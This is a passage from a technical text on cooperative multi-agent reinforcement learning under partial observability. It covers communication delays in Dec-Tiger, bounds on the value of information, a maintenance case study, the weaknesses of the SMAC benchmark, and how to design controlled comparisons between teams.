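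A lost message does limited harm if both agents notice the loss, because they can fall back on the plan without communication. In three-step Dec-Tiger, if the exchange before the last step fails with probability q, the average return is 13.02 − 7.82q. A 10% failure rate lowers it from 13.02 to 12.23.

An unnoticed loss is more dangerous when silence has a meaning. Under the rule "open the right-hand door unless someone has heard two rights", suppose agent 1 has heard two rights but its call for an exchange gets lost. If agent 2 hasn't heard two rights itself, it takes the silence as a signal to open the right-hand door, which has a 0.90 probability of hiding the tiger. An acknowledgement could confirm to agent 1 that its message arrived, but acknowledgements use resources and can get lost too.

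Late messages call for a plan that covers both possibilities. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis (2008), in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, assume that the agents' observations reach each other in time with probability p and otherwise arrive one step late. The value of a joint action is then

Q = R + p F_now + (1 − p) F_late

where R is the immediate reward, and F_now and F_late are the best expected future returns in the two cases. If the messages arrive in time, the agents choose a joint action using all their observations. Otherwise, each combines its latest private observation with the older information they share.

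In 20-step Dec-Tiger, the return rose steadily with p, the probability that a message arrives on time. In a small grid task, raising p from 0 to 1 changed the return by only about 1%. The value of p assumed during planning also mattered. In a task where two robots must meet in a corner, a plan that assumed perfect communication did very badly when messages were always late, while a plan made for p = 0.5 did well at every actual value of p.

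For longer delays, Spaan and colleagues have the agents ignore their private observations and act only on common information until communication resumes. The agents give up some knowledge but stay coordinated. This method did better than a similar one that planned as if future messages would always arrive in time.

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* covers teams whose contact depends on where they are and what they do. For its version of Dec-Tiger, with a 75% chance of contact whenever both agents listen, the paper reports these best returns:

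| Steps | No contact | Intermittent contact | Pooled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| 9 | 15.6 | 30.9 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 |

The middle column seems too low for the rule as described. Suppose the agents listen until they make contact, open a door together if their latest sounds agree, and otherwise listen again. This simple plan ignores everything they heard before the latest round, yet it would earn about 36.5 over eight steps. Either the experiments used a stricter rule for contact, or 27.2 isn't the optimum. (The paper's appendix also gives the accuracy of hearing as 75%, but the other two columns match the usual 85%.)

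The benefit of intermittent communication varied across other tasks. It didn't help in the firefighting problem, where even pooling observations raised the three-step return only from −5.737 to −5.723. In box pushing, it worked as well as pooling all observations.

The benefit of communication also depends on where the agents can make contact. In a five-step task with two Mars rovers, the best return was 13.27 without contact and 14.39 with pooled observations. Allowing contact near the sites where both rovers have to drill together was enough to reach 14.39, but allowing it only near the sites that one rover can survey alone gave no improvement over 13.27.

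Agents that know where they can communicate can plan their movements accordingly. Spaan and colleagues gave two robots a choice of routes to their meeting point. Messages always arrived late on the lower-penalty route but in time on the higher-penalty one. The robots took the higher-penalty route and scored 5.22. When messages were late everywhere, they took the lower-penalty route and scored 2.61.

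## Measuring what limited views cost a team

A team may do badly because its agents see too little, because they have learned poorly, or because the task would be hard even for fully informed agents. Researchers can't tell which from the return alone. They have to compare the team with others that face the same task with more or less information, preferably teams whose best possible return is known.

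### Four levels of information

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP, the best returns at four levels of information have a fixed order:

no communication ≤ sharing one step late ≤ sharing at once ≤ state known

A team that receives its teammates' observations early can imitate one that receives them late by waiting to use them, so a shorter delay can't lower the best return. Knowing the state can't lower it either, because a team that knows the state can sample observations with the right probabilities and respond to those.

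In three-step Dec-Tiger the four values are 5.19, 8.82, 13.02 and 60. Each difference has its own meaning:

- The step from sharing at once to knowing the state measures the loss from what nobody on the team has observed.
- The step from late to immediate sharing is the value of teammates' newest observations.
- The step from no communication to late sharing is the value of their older ones.

Any shortfall below the first value comes from poor learning or planning. If a trained team averages 4 in three-step Dec-Tiger, its score is 9 below the pooled-observation value, but 7.8 of that gap is unavoidable without communication. Better training could recover only the remaining 1.2.

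In large tasks, researchers usually know only one upper bound on the team's return, either the pooled-observation value or the return with the state known. Comparing a good team with such a bound can make it look bad. The optimal Dec-Tiger team earns only 40% of the pooled-observation value and 9% of the return with the state known. In their work on faster exact search, Oliehoek and colleagues call such bounds too loose for benchmarking. They also warn against comparing approximate methods only with each other, because this can't show whether all of them are far from the optimum. How loose a bound is depends on the task. In the firefighting problem, pooling hardly raises the return, so the pooled-observation value is an excellent reference.

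A tighter bound doesn't always lead to a better policy, either. Oliehoek and colleagues tried a version of Dec-Tiger in which the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8. They planned four steps, one at a time, using each bound to estimate future rewards. The loosest and tightest bounds both led to the optimal policy, but the middle one, which assumes immediate sharing, did not.

### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

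In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues compared trained teams with a near-optimal controller that sees everything. Their system has four components, each with its own agent, and works as long as at least k components work. Redundancy increases as k falls, from none when k is 4 to a system that needs only one working component when k is 1.

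A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step its agent can do nothing, inspect it at a cost of 3 to 8, or repair it at a cost of 30 to 90. An inspection reports the true condition at least 80% of the time, and without one the agent observes nothing useful. A fixed mobilisation charge of 4 encourages the agents to intervene at the same time. The team also pays 750 times the probability of system failure. It aims to minimise the total discounted cost.

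Agents with local information receive the exact belief about their own component, computed with Bayes' rule from the known model. Because the components deteriorate independently, information from teammates wouldn't make that belief more accurate. These agents don't know the condition of the other components or what their teammates are about to do.

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms, with ten runs each. Two of them, DDQN and JAC, see all four beliefs and choose one joint action. DCMAC also sees all four beliefs but chooses each agent's action separately. The other six act on local beliefs: MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX, VDN and two further actor–critic methods, IACC and IAC. The reference policy came from SARSOP, a planner for single-agent POMDPs. The table shows how far the best run of each method exceeded the reference cost:

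| Components needed (k) | Reference cost | JAC: all beliefs, joint choice | DCMAC: all beliefs, separate choices | Best method with local beliefs | Average of DCMAC and the six local methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | −0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 303.9 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 138.6 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 50.4 | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 10.3% |

(The −0.1% is within sampling error.)

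The average gap rises from 0.3% to 10.3% as redundancy increases, and the same pattern appears with fewer components, no mobilisation charge or a lower failure penalty. But limited views can't explain the whole gap. With k = 1, DCMAC has a full view and still has a gap of 6.8%, slightly more than the best run with local beliefs. With k = 3, the fully centralised JAC does worse than the average decentralised method.

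Redundancy makes it harder to learn which agents should act. Each agent can keep its own component working if every component is essential. When one working component is enough, the reference policy maintains the two that are cheapest to repair and lets the others fail. DCMAC's best run maintained only one, and four of the ten JAC runs ended at about the same cost.

A small example shows how this can go wrong even with full information. Two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and the penalty if the system stays down is 240. The system needs only one working component, so only the cheaper repair is necessary. VDN, which adds up one value per agent, fits these payoffs best when it values repair above doing nothing by 70 for the first agent and 90 for the second. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 80 instead of 30. QMIX can represent the right joint action, contrary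 to what Bhustali and colleagues argue, because it can rank "do nothing" highest for one agent and "repair" highest for the other, although some of its other values will then be wrong.

Part of the gap may arise because the agents don't receive the time step. A controller that sees every belief doesn't need it to act optimally in an endless task, which is why it was left out, but separate agents could use it to take turns without sending messages. In the best team with local beliefs, two agents used their beliefs to track time instead. They never inspected, so their beliefs changed predictably, and each repaired its component every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7. An agent that inspects gets a random result and loses its place in such a cycle.

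The percentages also need some care:

- SARSOP ran for 48 hours without closing the gap between its bounds. With k = 1, the lowest possible cost could be anywhere from about 43.7 to 50.4, so the true losses may be larger.
- In absolute terms, the average loss is 2.0, 6.6, 7.8 and 5.2 as k falls from 4 to 1. It peaks at k = 2, and the percentage keeps rising after that only because the reference cost falls faster.
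- The figures describe each method's best run. With k = 1, the median runs of the same seven methods cost 16% more than the reference on average.

The best runs of all seven methods easily beat the best hand-designed maintenance rule, which costs 70.2 with k = 1, so the results would have looked like a success without the reference.

### StarCraft battles that agents could fight blind

Most benchmarks have no such reference, and some may not test partial observability at all. The best-known example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which was released in 2019 and was for several years the most popular test of centralised training with decentralised execution. In each of its 14 scenarios, a team of agents fights a small battle against the game's built-in opponent. Each agent controls one unit, which sees only part of the battlefield. By 2022, teams trained with the leading methods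 won nearly every battle in most scenarios.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only the time step and their own identification number. Such agents can't react to what happens, so they can only replay a sequence of actions. When trained with MAPPO, they did as well as agents with normal observations in several scenarios. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX learned a good policy this way in all but four scenarios. In another test, the researchers predicted QMIX's estimate of the team's return from the time step alone, with an error below 12% in all but one of the scenarios examined.

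The cause was a lack of randomness. Each scenario always began with the same units in the same places, so battles unfolded in much the same way. If nothing in a task is random, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal and it doesn't matter what the agents can see. Agents in SMAC also missed little that mattered, since units could see further than they could shoot.

SMACv2 draws the units and their starting positions at random and uses the game's real sight and attack ranges. Agents that observed only the time step failed in every scenario. QMIX and MAPPO, which had nearly solved SMAC, won far less often on SMACv2, especially when outnumbered.

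This shows that agents in SMACv2 need to look at the battlefield, but not that they need information their teammates have. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version with *meaningful* partial observability, which they define as one agent seeing something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other can't see or work out. In this version, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. For every other agent, a single random draw decides whether it can see that enemy for the rest of the battle, with probability p that it can.

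Trained teams came close to solving several of the battles with p = 1, but they struggled with p = 0 and did hardly better with p = 0.5. Because only the agents' views change, this comparison measures the effect of limited views much more directly than a win rate does. The results for p = 0 and p = 1 were nearly the same until Ellis and colleagues removed each agent's list of the enemies it could currently attack. They suspect that the list encouraged agents to favour attacking, but it also revealed which enemies were in range, including ones an agent wasn't supposed to see.

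### Do newer benchmarks need memory?

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without recurrent memory on 37 popular scenarios, using ten runs for each version. They counted memory as useful if it significantly raised the return and the agents' actions depended on their histories.

| Benchmark | Task | Scenarios where memory helped |
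|---|---|---|
| MPE | Simple moving agents cover landmarks or guide each other | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | A re-creation of the SMAC battles | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | The same, in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Agents control different joints of one simulated robot | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | The card game, with two players | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | Cooks share a fully visible kitchen | 0 of 5 |
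| Overcooked V2 | The same, with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about two such results, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 16. The MaBrax result agrees with *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), which reports that agents completely unaware of their teammates do fairly well in some tasks of this kind.

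A zero in the table is harder to interpret. In nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 kitchens, the typical difference favoured the agents *without* memory. Memory can't lower the best possible return, so the recurrent networks must have learned less well, and their weaker learning might have hidden a real need for memory. Tessera and colleagues take this view of Hanabi, concluding that IPPO and MAPPO failed to use their memory well.

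A recurrent network's ability to count steps could explain the positive results for the original SMAX maps, even if hidden information played no part. Agents without memory can't replay a fixed sequence of actions unless they receive the time, and such a sequence was often enough to win in SMAC.

Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's history helps predict a teammate's action when the teammate's own history is already known. They found an effect in 26 scenarios and treat it as a sign that private information matters. But in a Dec-POMDP, an agent chooses its action from its own history, which includes any messages it has received. Once that history is known, another agent's history can't improve the prediction, so the true value of this measure is zero. Positive estimates must come from errors in estimating it from samples, so the comparison of returns is better evidence.

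For single agents, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes only tasks where results improve when an agent copes better with partial observability. For communication, *HiComm* (2026) compares its method with a floor (a team with partial observations and no messages) and a ceiling (a team with full observations). It makes this comparison in SMACv2, football with a limited sensing radius and computer network defence. It also measures how much information each receiver gets per episode. If the floor and ceiling are close in a task, that task can't show whether a communication method is any good.

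### A controlled comparison

A claim that a belief or communication method helps a team needs at least four reference teams, all trained with the same learning algorithm:

| Reference team | What each agent's network receives |
|---|---|
| Full state | The true state |
| Pooled observations | Every agent's history |
| Local history | The agent's own history |
| Last observation | The agent's own latest observation |

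A fifth team that receives only the time step and an identification number is cheap to add and would have exposed SMAC's weakness.

If the last two teams in the table do equally well, the experiment gives no evidence that the task needs memory. If the second and third do equally well, messages can add little. A good communication method should score between the second and third teams. A belief method without messages can't exceed the best return possible without communication, so even an excellent one may leave most of the gap to the pooled team.

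All of this assumes that the algorithm learns well in every condition. If the full-state team does worse than the local-history team, the differences reflect learning problems and don't measure the value of information.

The teams should differ only in their information. A network with more inputs usually has more weights, so the experimenter can give every team the largest network and fill the missing inputs with zeros. The last-observation team can use the same recurrent network with its memory reset at every step. Every team should receive the time step, so that the benefit of counting steps isn't attributed to memory. Agents should choose their actions separately in every condition, since the difference between JAC and DCMAC shows how much that can matter. Each team also needs its own tuning. Bhustali and colleagues tuned their algorithms only for k = 3, which may have added to the losses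 at k = 1. If a belief model learns from true states, one local-history team should train on the same labels.

Communication should be measured in bits, because messages vary greatly in size, and the count has to include everything the agents send, including any beliefs they exchange to decide whether to communicate. An agent that sends a memory of 128 numbers, at 32 bits each, to nine teammates uses 36,864 bits per step. It is also useful to compare the team with one that sends the same number of bits under a simple rule, such as sending its latest observation every few steps.

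Ten training runs per team is a reasonable minimum. Tessera and colleagues pair runs that share a random seed and use a signed-rank test, which is based on how often and by how much one method beats the other. With three pairs, the smallest one-sided p-value this test can give is 1/8, so even three wins can't reach the usual 5% level. With five pairs it is 1/32, so a method must win all five to reach that level. With ten, a method can lose a few close comparisons and still show a significant gain. It is also important to report all the runs, because the best run can hide how often training fails. In the maintenance study, two of the ten IAC runs with k = 1 cost more than four times the reference.

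It also helps to run the whole comparison first on a small problem with known answers. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the four reference teams should reach returns of 60, 13.02, 5.19 and −6. Agents that remember only one sound can do no better than −6, which they get by listening at every step. If the local-history team also stops at −6, it hasn't learned to use its memory, which would be harder to notice in a larger task.
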